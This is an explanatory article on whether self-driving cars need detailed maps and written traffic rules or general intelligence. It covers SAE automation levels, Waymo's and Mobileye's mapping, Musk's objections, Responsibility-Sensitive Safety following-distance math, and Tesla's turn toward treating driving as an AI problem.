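# Does full self-driving need detailed maps and world knowledge, or general intelligence?

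## What the dispute is about

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a person. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces the modern ones to 1994, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with cameras and a computer that could hold a lane and overtake in motorway traffic. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran competitions for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, first across a desert and then through a mock city. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers in several American cities without a driver.

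People who build self-driving cars and people who write about them disagree about what the software needs in order to drive. One claim is that driving is a bounded job, because roads come in a limited number of forms, traffic law is written down, and a company can survey a city before its cars arrive. On this view, software with this knowledge and good sensors can drive without being intelligent about anything else. The opposing claim is that driving is open-ended. Almost anything that happens in human life can happen in a road, so a car that copes everywhere would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle most tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones, without engineers rebuilding the system for each. A newer, intermediate view is that a model trained on a very broad range of text and images can supply enough common sense for driving while falling well short of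 general intelligence.

Suppose a driver in a country that drives on the right wants to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction they have never seen before. No green arrow holds that traffic back, so engineers call this an unprotected left turn.

### Level 4 and Level 5

Much of the disagreement about such a turn arises because people have different kinds of car in mind. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5, by how the person and the software divide the driving. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises software that steers and brakes. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must stay ready to take over when alerted.

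Level 4 does not need that person. The software does all the driving, and if something breaks it brings the car to a safe stop without help from anyone on board. It drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits: the system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions, that a typically skilled person could manage. No system has reached Level 5. SAE International's definition allows a Level 5 car to pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out that would stop a person too. A car able to drive every road in the United States would also qualify if only the law kept it out of Canada.

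Level 4 covers a wide range. Airport shuttles that run on fixed courses behind barriers have met the definition for decades, and a taxi that drove itself through all of Los Angeles in the rain would meet it too. Saying that Level 4 works therefore means little without naming the domain. Level 4 also allows some human help. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person off-site sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and clears the car to go on. The software still does all the driving, so the level stays the same, but the person supplies the common sense. Driverless cars that get this kind of help therefore don't prove that driving needs no common sense.

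Level 4 and Level 5 systems face different tests at the left turn. The developers of a Level 4 system can exclude the junction from its domain, or include it and survey it beforehand. Once they have surveyed it, only what happens there on the day can be unfamiliar in the ordinary sense. A Level 5 car might also go round the block to avoid a difficult turn, since SAE International does not count route choice as part of the driving task, but its developers cannot exclude the junction.

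In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer kraemahz defines full self-driving as unsupervised driving "through arbitrary road systems", which is Level 5. Kraemahz grants that Waymo's cars can operate in constrained urban environments, but sees the difficulty in situations outside those constraints, such as people boxing the car in or posing as road workers to rob it, or a sinkhole that has swallowed the road. This is so far consistent with what Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in an interview published as Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"*. He placed Waymo at Level 4 and described Level 5 as driving in any condition a person could, from remote mountain roads to extreme winter weather.

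Even once they agree on the levels, Dolgov and kraemahz disagree about what lies between them. Dolgov expects advances in AI to let Waymo widen its domains gradually, and thinks building confidence that the technology can manage any situation is a bigger obstacle to Level 5 than the capability itself. Kraemahz thinks an unconstrained environment makes it a different kind of problem, because the car must then predict people who are reacting to it and may be working against it. Neither statement settles much, because Dolgov's business is built on the gradual route and kraemahz lists hard cases without measuring how often they occur.

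SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver present, a car in which no one on board is doing the driving, and a car that automates any part of the driving. Tesla sold a system that needs constant human supervision as "Full Self-Driving" and, as Miller notes, added "Supervised" to the name only in early 2024.

### The steps of driving, and where prepared knowledge enters

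Engineers usually break automated driving into five steps. The system must work out where it is and where it is going, perceive what is around it, predict what other road users will do, plan its own movement, and then drive the vehicle. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) lists much the same steps.

In the left turn, locating means working out the car's position in the turning lane and its distance from the stop line. Perceiving means detecting the oncoming cars, the people on the crossing and the colour of the light. Predicting means judging, for example, whether the nearest oncoming car will go straight on or turn, and whether the man at the kerb is about to step out. Planning means choosing a gap and a path through it. Acting means operating the steering, accelerator and indicator.

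Prepared knowledge can enter at every step except perhaps the last. Its role is clearest in locating the car. Waymo's *Safety Report* (2020) describes detailed three-dimensional maps that the company builds before its cars drive in an area. The maps show road profiles, kerbs, lane markers, crossings, traffic lights and stop signs, and the software matches them against live sensor data to find the car's exact position without having to rely on GPS. The same maps help with later steps. The software can look for traffic lights at their recorded positions instead of searching the whole scene, and it can use recorded lane connections to narrow down where an oncoming car can go. Written traffic rules are used in planning to determine who must give way.

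Engineers call this kind of information a prior. The car has it before its sensors detect the scene, and weighs it against the sensor data. The table lists the facts the car needs for the left turn and the possible sources of each.

| What the driver must establish | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| Which lane may turn left, and into which lane it leads | The map, or the sensors if the paint is visible |
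| Which of several traffic lights governs that lane | The map, or the sensors together with experience of how junctions look |
| Who goes first on a plain green light | Written rules |
| How far off the oncoming car is, and how fast it is moving | The sensors |
| Whether a car is hidden behind the truck waiting opposite | Earlier sensor readings, and the knowledge that things do not vanish when out of sight |
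| What a flash of the oncoming car's headlights means | Common sense and local custom |
| Whether to obey a man in the road who is waving traffic through a red light | A rule that police officers outrank signals, and common sense to judge whether he is one |

The dispute over maps is about whether software can work out facts about lanes and traffic lights from its sensors reliably enough to drive without a map. A person does this at an unfamiliar junction, working out which light applies by looking. Everyone agrees that sensors must supply an oncoming car's speed, because no map could hold it.

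Waymo (2021), in a guide to its perception software, gives the example of a car that overtakes a slow truck on a freeway and disappears behind it. The software can allow for the hidden car before it merges. Engineers built this ability into a driving system as a specific skill, without general intelligence, even though it looks like common sense that a small child has.

Headlight flashes and waving men are harder, because their meaning depends on the place and what people there are doing. In a reply to kraemahz, one commenter described a custom from Karachi, learned from a woman who grew up there. If a motorcycle tries to stop beside a car waiting at a red light on a fairly empty road, the driver pulls away at once, because the rider may be a mugger. Maps don't record this custom, and traffic law forbids it. An engineer who had heard of it could write a rule for Karachi, and could do the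 same for any single fact of this sort once somebody had thought of it. Believers in general intelligence point to the facts nobody has thought of. These are individually rare but common in total, and engineers call them the long tail.

### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about self-driving mix up at least four separate choices: whether to use cameras alone or add lidar and radar, whether to use a detailed map, whether to build one network or a system of several parts, and whether the software's ability should be narrow or general. This is partly because companies decide on several of these together. Miller reports that Elon Musk dismissed both lidar and high-definition maps (accurate to centimetres) in the same presentation at a Tesla event in 2019.

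Tesla's engineers argue that people drive with their eyes alone, so cameras with enough computing power should manage too. Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Radar and lidar both work in glare and darkness where cameras fail. The dispute over knowledge and intelligence does not depend on which sensors are better, because even a perfect measurement of an oncoming car would not show which traffic light governs the lane or what a flash of the headlights means.

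Musk argued that a self-driving car either needs the map, and will fail when the road changes, or does not need it, in which case the company is wasting its time. This leaves out the possibility that a map makes driving safer or easier without being necessary, as a local driver's memory of a junction does.

The choice of architecture is between end-to-end and compound systems. An end-to-end system is one trained network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions. A compound system joins several trained models with engineered parts such as maps, rules and safety checks. *Compound AI*, by Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology to carmakers, describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting. The two designs can overlap. GM's *Compound AI* describes a design that keeps end-to-end training and adds basic physics and the rules of the road.

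Breadth of ability is also separate from whether a system is end-to-end or compound. An end-to-end network trained only on driving is narrow, no matter how little of it engineers wrote by hand, and a compound system can include a model with very broad knowledge of the world.

In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, describe Waymo as lidar-centred and compound, Tesla as camera-only and end-to-end, and Mobileye as camera-centred and compound. Mobileye is thus closer to Tesla on sensors but has a compound architecture like Waymo's. Mobileye competes with both companies, but its classification is enough to show that a view about lidar does not commit anyone to a view about architecture.

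The dispute over whether self-driving needs prepared knowledge or general intelligence is about two of the four choices, the map (with the written rules that usually come with it) and the breadth of ability.

### General intelligence and "AI-complete"

People who think driving needs general intelligence often call it AI-complete or, as in kraemahz's title, AGI-complete. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from computer science. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, and for a large class of other problems. The analogy suggests that solving one AI-complete task would in effect solve all of AI.

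Calling driving "AI-complete" is only an analogy with NP-completeness. A problem is called NP-complete when a proof connects it to other NP-complete problems, and nobody has such a proof for driving. In practice, people use "AI-complete" to say that a task seems very hard. The Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, describes such problems as "just too hard".

The roboticist Brooks wrote in 2019 that a machine with human-level capabilities ought certainly to be able to drive, but that a self-driving car does not need general human-level intelligence. Calling driving AI-complete means claiming that driving requires general intelligence, which takes a separate argument from showing that general intelligence would be enough.

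The history of the label "AI-complete" gives some reason for caution. The first example in The Jargon File is "The Vision Problem", or giving a machine sight equal to a person's. The entry reports that, as of 2003, every attempt had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problem seemed to require. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won a leading image-recognition contest, and, as Miller recounts, it became feasible to detect cars and pedestrians in camera images with high accuracy. This is a smaller problem than seeing everything a person sees, but it was the one a car needed solved.

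Driving may divide in the same way. Handling the left turn as well as a wise person would in every possible situation, even when a fake police officer is directing traffic, could take something close to general intelligence, but handling it as safely as drivers usually do is an easier standard to meet. In another reply to kraemahz, a commenter argued that people don't deal especially well with being boxed in or deceived on the road either.

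Regulators have chosen something like the lower bar. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that this test applies within the system's operational design domain. The rules set a standard of performance without prescribing how engineers should meet it, so a manufacturer may use a detailed map, a broadly trained model or both, provided it can demonstrate that the car drives well enough where it is allowed to go.

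## The case for detailed maps and written traffic rules

Waymo and Mobileye hold that a car should have the fixed facts about a junction in memory before it gets there. They admit that a machine lacks the context and understanding that a person relies on when driving an unfamiliar road, so, as Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019) argues, a map has to fill the gap. The map therefore replaces some of the intelligence that other people think a car must have. Written rules do the same for driving behavior, since software that is given a formula for following distance does not have to learn one from examples.

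### How Waymo builds and uses a map

Waymo begins mapping a new area by having people drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while the lidar builds a three-dimensional picture, according to its 2020 post on mapping. The mapping company HERE runs similar survey vehicles. Their lidar measures distances in every direction ten times a second, and software combines these with the car's position and orientation to locate every point on the Earth. The result is detailed enough to show centimetre-sized bumps and the slope of the road.

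According to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, engineers turn a cloud of points into a map by deleting pedestrians and anything else that will have moved by the next visit. Then they label what remains, such as the edge of the road.

The labels are organised in layers. One covers geometry, such as the height of a kerb and the width of an intersection, two examples from Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016). Another covers lanes, with their merges, crossings and speed limits. A further layer records where signs and signals are and which lanes they apply to. Fairfield and Urmson explained the use of mapping signals in a Google paper, *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011). Lidar and radar cannot detect whether a light is red or green, so the car depends on its cameras, and the software identifies the colour more reliably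 when the map helps it predict where the light will appear in the image.

Maps can also include local law. San Francisco has Safety Zones, where buses and streetcars drop people off. Cars passing a bus stopped beside one must not exceed 10 mph unless a sign there gives a different rule. Waymo records these zones in its map, which links the rule to specific stretches of road. In car parks, where painted signs are often missing, its staff add "implied stops" and mark service lanes as off limits. Waymo tests the finished map before the rest of the fleet gets it.

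*Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams* (brad, 2019) describes how a car usually finds its position on a detailed map. GPS gives a rough position, and the software then searches that part of the map for the place that best matches the current sensor data. In 2016, Waymo said its own matching was accurate to 10 cm. Ordinary navigation apps are accurate to a few metres, and Mobileye points out that an error of that size could place a car in oncoming traffic instead of the right lane.

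Once the software has lined up the map with the sensor data, anything that doesn't match is either a movable object or a change to the road. If the road has changed, for example because a lane is closed, a Waymo car can replan its route and report the change to the operations centre and the other cars. Lasting changes, such as a new crossing, go into the map, sometimes after someone on the mapping team has checked them.

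Gigaflop, a commenter on brad's post, objected that rain, glare and reflections also make sensor data differ from the map, so unless the software is very robust, it will report a changed road in every frame. Brad never fully answered this. A year later, in Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020), Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, similarly called detecting changes "extremely difficult". Waymo says it has automated most of the job.

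### What the map saves the car from working out

A map includes some things a car's sensors can't detect. If a parked truck hides a stop sign, or someone has knocked the sign over, the map still shows it. The map also shows what is around the next bend, beyond the reach of any sensor.

Other facts are visible but hard to interpret, such as which light governs the left-turn lane or where to stop. Waymo says its software doesn't need a map to detect a vehicle approaching from a side street, but the map shows that the vehicle has a stop sign. If the vehicle is coming too fast to stop, the software can react at once. Shops with roller shutters and dropped kerbs look a lot like driveways, and the map records which of them a car might pull out of.

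A map can also help software reject false detections. In 2021 a Tesla owner filmed his car repeatedly slowing for a low moon, which it mistook for a yellow traffic light (Axios, *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps*, 2021). Software with a map of the lights has a strong reason to reject a light where the map has none. A more dangerous mistake can happen at motorway exits, where the painted wedge between the exit and the main road can look like a lane but leads to a barrier. A comment under *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR*, another post on brad's blog, discusses a driver named Huang who died at such a place. The commenter thought a person might well misread the wedge too, but only on the first visit, because afterwards it would be part of their mental map.

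Waymo adds that with permanent features already mapped, the software can focus on whatever moves. A map can record a stop sign behind the parked truck, but not a child standing there. Waymo's engineers found a small version of this problem at the walled enclosures around dumpsters, where a shopping trolley or a person can emerge without warning. A map can show the car where the enclosure is, but the engineers still had to teach the software to pass it slowly.

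### Mobileye's crowd-sourced map

Waymo sends out its own cars to map roads, while Mobileye builds its map from the journeys of ordinary drivers. Carmakers fit Mobileye's cameras and chips to the cars they sell, for driver assistance. Software on the chip picks out lane markings, kerbs, signs and poles and turns them into coordinates. The car uploads the coordinates but not the video, so it sends only about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. If a thousand cars have already driven a stretch of motorway that day, Mobileye's server can skip the data from the next one. Mobileye's software combines the uploads into a map and updates it automatically where new uploads differ.

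Mobileye argues that maps built from data collected as people drive are better than survey maps as well as cheaper. Survey maps are designed for global accuracy, with every object in the right position on the Earth's surface. According to Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021), a car only needs to have the right position relative to things within about 200 metres, and the company aims for 10 cm accuracy within that distance. Driving data can also show things that a survey of kerbs would not, such as where to stop for a clear view at a junction, or how fast traffic actually moves, whatever the posted limit. Mobileye's product page lists a layer of "driving culture and traffic rules".

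Mobileye's maps cover far more road than Waymo's. By July 2026, the company put its coverage at more than 95 per cent of public roads in the United States and Europe, according to *Mobileye to supply cloud-enhanced ADAS for future Stellantis models* (Vimal, 2026). Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) describes mapping "all of Japan" in 24 hours, with about 25,000 km of road in a 400-megabyte file. This can only have been the main routes, because Japan has more than a million kilometres of road.

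The bigger reservation is about how the maps are used. Waymo's maps serve cars with nobody at the wheel. The Japanese map went into consumer cars, and the Stellantis agreement is for driver assistance, with integration from 2027. Mobileye has shown that a useful map can cover nearly everywhere at low cost. It is harder to show that a map made by passing cameras is good enough when no person is responsible for the driving, and coverage figures don't measure that.

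### Musk's dilemma

Elon Musk made the best-known argument against detailed maps in 2019, when he said that a map is dangerous if the car needs it and useless if it does not. According to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*, he called precision maps a "really bad idea" that makes a system "extremely brittle", and said that Tesla had briefly tried high-precision lane lines before abandoning them as a mistake. SAE's *The Navigator* (2021) noted that almost every other developer disagreed with him.

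Waymo replied in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company calls the map "a powerful 'prior'" and treats it as "another input" alongside the sensors, a kind of memory. It says the map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Waymo also uses maps to "jump-start" validation, the work of establishing that its cars are safe in a new area, so that the first paid trip there can be driverless.

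Treating the map as one input among several addresses one side of the dilemma, the claim that the map is useless, because a map can make a car safer without being necessary. Brad objected to Musk that a car able to drive without a map can also make one, so it might as well remember what the road looked like last time. Tesla does something similar. Karpathy said that the company built its own maps and combined them with vision in "all kinds of" ways, though without centimetre accuracy.

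The objection that relying on maps is dangerous is harder to dismiss. A changed road makes a mapped car unsafe only if the software misses the change, or notices it and has no safe way to respond. Cones and a closed lane are easy to notice, and the car can slow down, go another way or stop, so Waymo's answer works in the ordinary case. But Waymo also says the map is most useful in poor visibility, which is when the car is least able to check it. An out-of-date map is therefore most likely to cause harm when the car depends on it most.

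An example with invented numbers shows how much a map can help. Suppose a truck hides a certain stop sign on one pass in a hundred, and the map is wrong about that sign on one day in a thousand. A car that relies on its cameras alone misses the sign once in a hundred passes. A car that also has the map misses it only when both the cameras and the map fail, which is once in 100,000 passes if the failures are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because roadworks bring trucks and new signs on the same day. The car with the map still misses the sign far less often, and when the sign is both new and hidden, the car without a map misses it too. A map can make the car do worse when outdated information overrides a faint but correct reading from the sensors.

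Whether that happens depends on how much the software actually relies on the map, and "another input" describes how the software is meant to use it. Karpathy thought that cars like Waymo's were "on rails". Researchers can test how much software relies on a map by removing or corrupting the map and watching what the software does, as some have done.

Waymo does not treat the map as optional, either. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that better AI cannot fully make up for missing sensors or missing maps. This is consistent with calling the map "another input" if "need" is relative to a standard. Waymo's cars may be able to drive without a map and still need one to be as safe as Waymo wants. (As Axios observed, the company has every reason to set a standard that its rivals find expensive.) This position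 survives Musk's argument, but it limits where Waymo can operate, since the company will not send empty cars where it has no map. "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving," Musk said in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). That is right as a definition of Level 5, but it does not count against a Level 4 taxi, because Level 4 by definition allows such limits.

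### What maps cost

If a car can drive only where it has a map, the cost of mapping limits where it can go. Karpathy argued against maps mainly because of this cost. He said that building lidar maps at the scale on which Tesla sells cars would be "extremely expensive", and that the company would then have to maintain them. Shashua of Mobileye agrees that the survey method is expensive. In an article from UKi Media & Events, he put it at about $10 million per city before updates. Like Tesla, Huawei chose to do without precision maps, dropping them from its driving systems because of the expense, according to an April 2023 Nikkei report reposted by the forum user firsttruck.

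Keeping a detailed map current may be harder than making it. Map Happenings' *The Religious Question of HD Maps*, by a veteran of three digital-map companies, gives the example of a survey car passing a crew that is replacing a four-way stop with traffic lights, so the map is out of date before it is finished. The United States has about four million miles of road, and no private fleet can drive all of it every day. The essay concludes that Tesla, with about two million cars on the road at the time, was the only company that could keep such a map current, and it had chosen not to make one.

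The strength of the objection depends on what a company sells. At Shashua's figure, surveying the hundred largest American cities once would cost a billion dollars. A taxi company can spend that money one city at a time and earn fares in each. Its cars then drive the same streets all day, so they recheck the map while carrying passengers. A carmaker whose customers expect the system to work on any road has no fares to fund the mapping, and few cars to recheck the map on roads that few people use.

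Mobileye's map is a fairly good answer to the second situation. Erez Dagan, a Mobileye executive, wrote in a post for Mapbox that a map can support automated driving only if its refresh rate is extremely high, and he proposed crowdsourcing the updates from camera-equipped cars. This works best on busy roads. If only one suitable car a week uses a track, the map of that track can be up to a week old even if every trip updates it. The cost objection is therefore weak against using maps for driverless taxis in cities, but stronger against relying on them for a car that goes everywhere.

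### Traffic rules as mathematics

Mobileye's best-known piece of written driving knowledge is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of definitions of when a car is driving carefully enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought that test mileage could never show that a car was safe. People have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which is 30 million miles at 30 mph. A car would have to drive at least that far before its record was much evidence of safety, and even then it might have been lucky. They prove that a system with an accident rate of one in N hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of completing N hours without an accident. For rare accidents the true figure is nearer 37 per cent. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than a person would take 30 billion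 miles, and any change to the software would reset the count. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles have since passed the 30 million mark, though its software kept changing along the way.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety model that engineers could prove a car follows. Tort law requires people to take reasonable care, and RSS turns this into five mathematical rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others do not give it. It must be careful where it cannot see well, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

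The rule about hitting someone from behind is the easiest to follow in detail. Imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it plausibly can, $a_{\text{hard}}$. The car behind takes a reaction time $\rho$ to respond, and during that time it may even be speeding up, at a rate of up to $a_{\text{accel}}$. Then it brakes, at a rate of at least $a_{\text{gentle}}$, until it stops. If the rear car is travelling at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

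$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{hard}}} \,\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative answer counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

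If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and the front car brakes at the hardest assumed rate, 8 m/s², it stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s reaction time, covering 10 + 0.375 m and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at the gentlest assumed rate, 4 m/s², and stops after another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 m, for a total of 68.2 m. The gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances, about 43 m.

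If the gap falls below this distance, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. After its reaction time, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too short. The distance allows for the worst case, so there can be no collision before the danger ends, and the same argument applies to every later dangerous moment. With many cars around, the software calculates the acceleration limit that each one imposes and applies the strictest, which takes little computation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the same-lane part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and proved it both safe and optimal.

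The proof's guarantee depends on numbers that come from outside the proof. The table repeats the 20 m/s example with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change from the worked example | Safe gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 2.2 |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, not 4 | 24 m | 1.2 |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 48 m | 2.4 |
| The front car can stop dead | 68 m | 3.4 |
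| Reaction time is 1.5 s, not 0.5 s | 83 m | 4.2 |

If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds. If engineers set the maximum very high to be safe, the car acts as if everything ahead could stop instantly, and it holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the numbers. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz make a similar argument in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023) about how fast a car should pass a row of parked vehicles. Driving more slowly is safer if a child runs out, but it delays everyone else. They think society should decide that trade-off openly, which is hard to do when the choice is made somewhere inside a neural network.

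Under RSS, the car must plan for anything that could be hidden behind the parked truck, except behaviour that the model classes as unreasonable. For hidden vehicles, the limits of reasonable speed depend on where they are on the map and who has priority, so the written rule uses the map directly. The rule for hidden pedestrians is simpler, because the car may assume that they will not step suddenly into its path. If a child does, the car might hit the child without breaking any of the model's rules. RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one, and some people will think that this is too weak in cases like this.

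### Checking each planned path

Waymo's driving software proposes paths, and a separate onboard system checks each one against written limits based on physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo calls this system a "hard backstop" against paths that would break a limit or risk a collision. It added the system because it thinks a purely end-to-end system is too opaque to trust. Thirumalai told Axios that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates.

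Checking a path is a much smaller job than inventing one, so the driving models can be large and hard to inspect if a simpler system checks their paths before the car follows them. But Waymo's checker is less like RSS than it first sounds. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says that it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", so nobody can prove things about it the way they have used KeYmaera X to prove things about following distance. Any such checker also depends on perception. If the sensors have missed a cyclist, a path through the cyclist will pass as legal and physically sound.

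### Mobileye's argument for compound systems

*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) gives the fullest argument against leaving all of this to a big enough network and enough data. It uses the statistical tradeoff between bias and variance. A learning system has bias if its design is too restricted to capture everything that matters on the road, and variance if it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Restricting the design reduces variance but adds bias.

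A compound system plans from a description of the scene that lists and measures the road users, lanes and obstacles. The planning software can't use anything the description omits, which is a source of bias. An end-to-end network has no such bottleneck, but it has to learn from driving data alone that vehicles are worth noticing. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a piece of farm machinery, which cars pass at the side of the road far more often than they find directly ahead. A system that must label every vehicle in view learns from every sighting, while a network trained only on steering and braking learns something useful when the machine is in the way. In their terms, Mobileye's map and RSS are further restrictions like the scene description, and Mobileye has since described RSS as covering principles that software does not need to learn.

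Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimate how long the alternative would take. Carmakers who work with Mobileye want ten million hours between failures. In spring 2024, public data on Tesla's supervised system suggested about ten hours. Suppose that Tesla reached one million hours, and that the remaining danger consisted of a thousand rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. To reach ten million hours, engineers would have to fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would encounter about one of these situations a day, so they put the time needed at three years. The wait would be longer under their own assumptions, because unfixed situations turn up less often as more are fixed. Encountering 900 of the thousand would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare situations are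 really distributed, and that the true distribution could be more favorable than this.

As evidence that the bias of an engineered system is tolerable, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point to Waymo, which had cars on the road without drivers. Waymo now fits their argument less well, because it favours a few large models over many specialised ones, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It has kept the map and the path checker but given up much of the hand-built structure between them. End-to-end networks have moved toward more structure. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say that such a network can have a second output that describes the scene, and they suspect that Tesla's does. The remaining argument, that a system should use an exact method where one exists, is narrower and therefore more convincing. ChatGPT uses a short program for long multiplication, and a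 car can use one to calculate its following distance.

### Drivers who ignore the rules

People do not drive strictly by the rules, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede in their paper. At 30 m/s, a car with strong brakes needs 45 m to stop, and motorway drivers commonly follow at much less than that. If a car keeps a long gap, other cars will move into it, and the car must drop back each time. Musk went further at the 2019 event, saying that drivers can get through heavy Los Angeles traffic only if they accept a slight chance of a minor collision. New Atlas reports that he planned an aggressive mode for customers who accepted that risk.

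The objection is weaker against RSS than against a literal reading of the traffic code, because RSS defines reasonable care with adjustable numbers. Changing one assumption about braking cut the gap in the example from 43 m to 24 m, and a regulator who wanted driverless cars to keep up with traffic could make that change. Mobileye's map does something similar for speed by recording how fast people actually drive. In both cases, someone has to decide which common habits are custom and which are just bad driving. Developers of systems that learn by imitation have to make the same decision. Musk has said, for example, that Tesla had to remove clips of drivers rolling through stop signs from its training data.

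People who break traffic rules are less of a problem than they seem. A car with a map can recognise a vehicle coming the wrong way down a one-way street, and Waymo has published a video of one of its cars giving way to such a driver. Situations with no rule to break are harder. Stephanie Villegas, who ran Waymo's staged tests, called car parks "kind of lawless". A person getting into a parked car may wave to show that the space is about to come free, or that it isn't, and another driver can usually tell which. Waymo can survey every bay and dumpster, but the survey doesn't cover what the wave means. "A self-driving car is not social," Villegas said, and her team had to rehearse such scenes on an old air base and change the software each time it got one wrong.

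## The case that driving anywhere needs general AI

Waymo's staff could rehearse a wave in a car park because somebody had thought of it, but people who think driving needs general AI worry that a car that drives everywhere will keep running into situations nobody has thought of. Elon Musk has partly come to share this view through trying to build such a car.

### How Tesla came to treat driving as an AI problem

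At the 2019 event where Musk dismissed lidar and detailed maps, Andrej Karpathy gave the technical case for doing without them. As Miller recounts, Karpathy told the audience that they had driven there using their own vision and neural networks: "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes." Road builders make signs, lights and markings for people to look at, so drivers can see the information they need. To handle the strange things that happen on roads, Karpathy proposed training a large enough network on a large and varied enough collection of them.

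The fact that people can drive by sight is a good argument about sensors, but it doesn't show how much they also rely on what they know. The people in that auditorium had driven there using their eyes and their knowledge of ice, toddlers and other drivers' tempers. When a company does without lidar and a detailed map, its software has to work out from camera images whatever the lidar and map would have supplied, so driving by sight requires more capable AI.

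In July 2020, Elon Musk told a conference in Shanghai that there were "no fundamental challenges remaining" for Level 5, only many small problems, according to TechTalks' *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020). But by the spring of 2021 he was telling investors that Tesla had to solve "a pretty significant part of artificial intelligence", because the road system is "designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers", according to Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. That July, when a Tesla owner teased him about a late software release, he tweeted that generalized self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Didn't Realize How Hard Self-Driving Would Be* quotes the full tweet, in which he also wrote, "Nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality", and admitted that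 he hadn't expected the problem to be so hard.

The remark about road design supports Musk less than it seems to, because the engineers who designed roads for eyes and brains also tried to make them easy to understand. A stop sign has the same shape and colour all over a country so that a tired person of ordinary ability can read it at a glance. The difficult parts of driving come from things nobody designed, such as chickens in the road.

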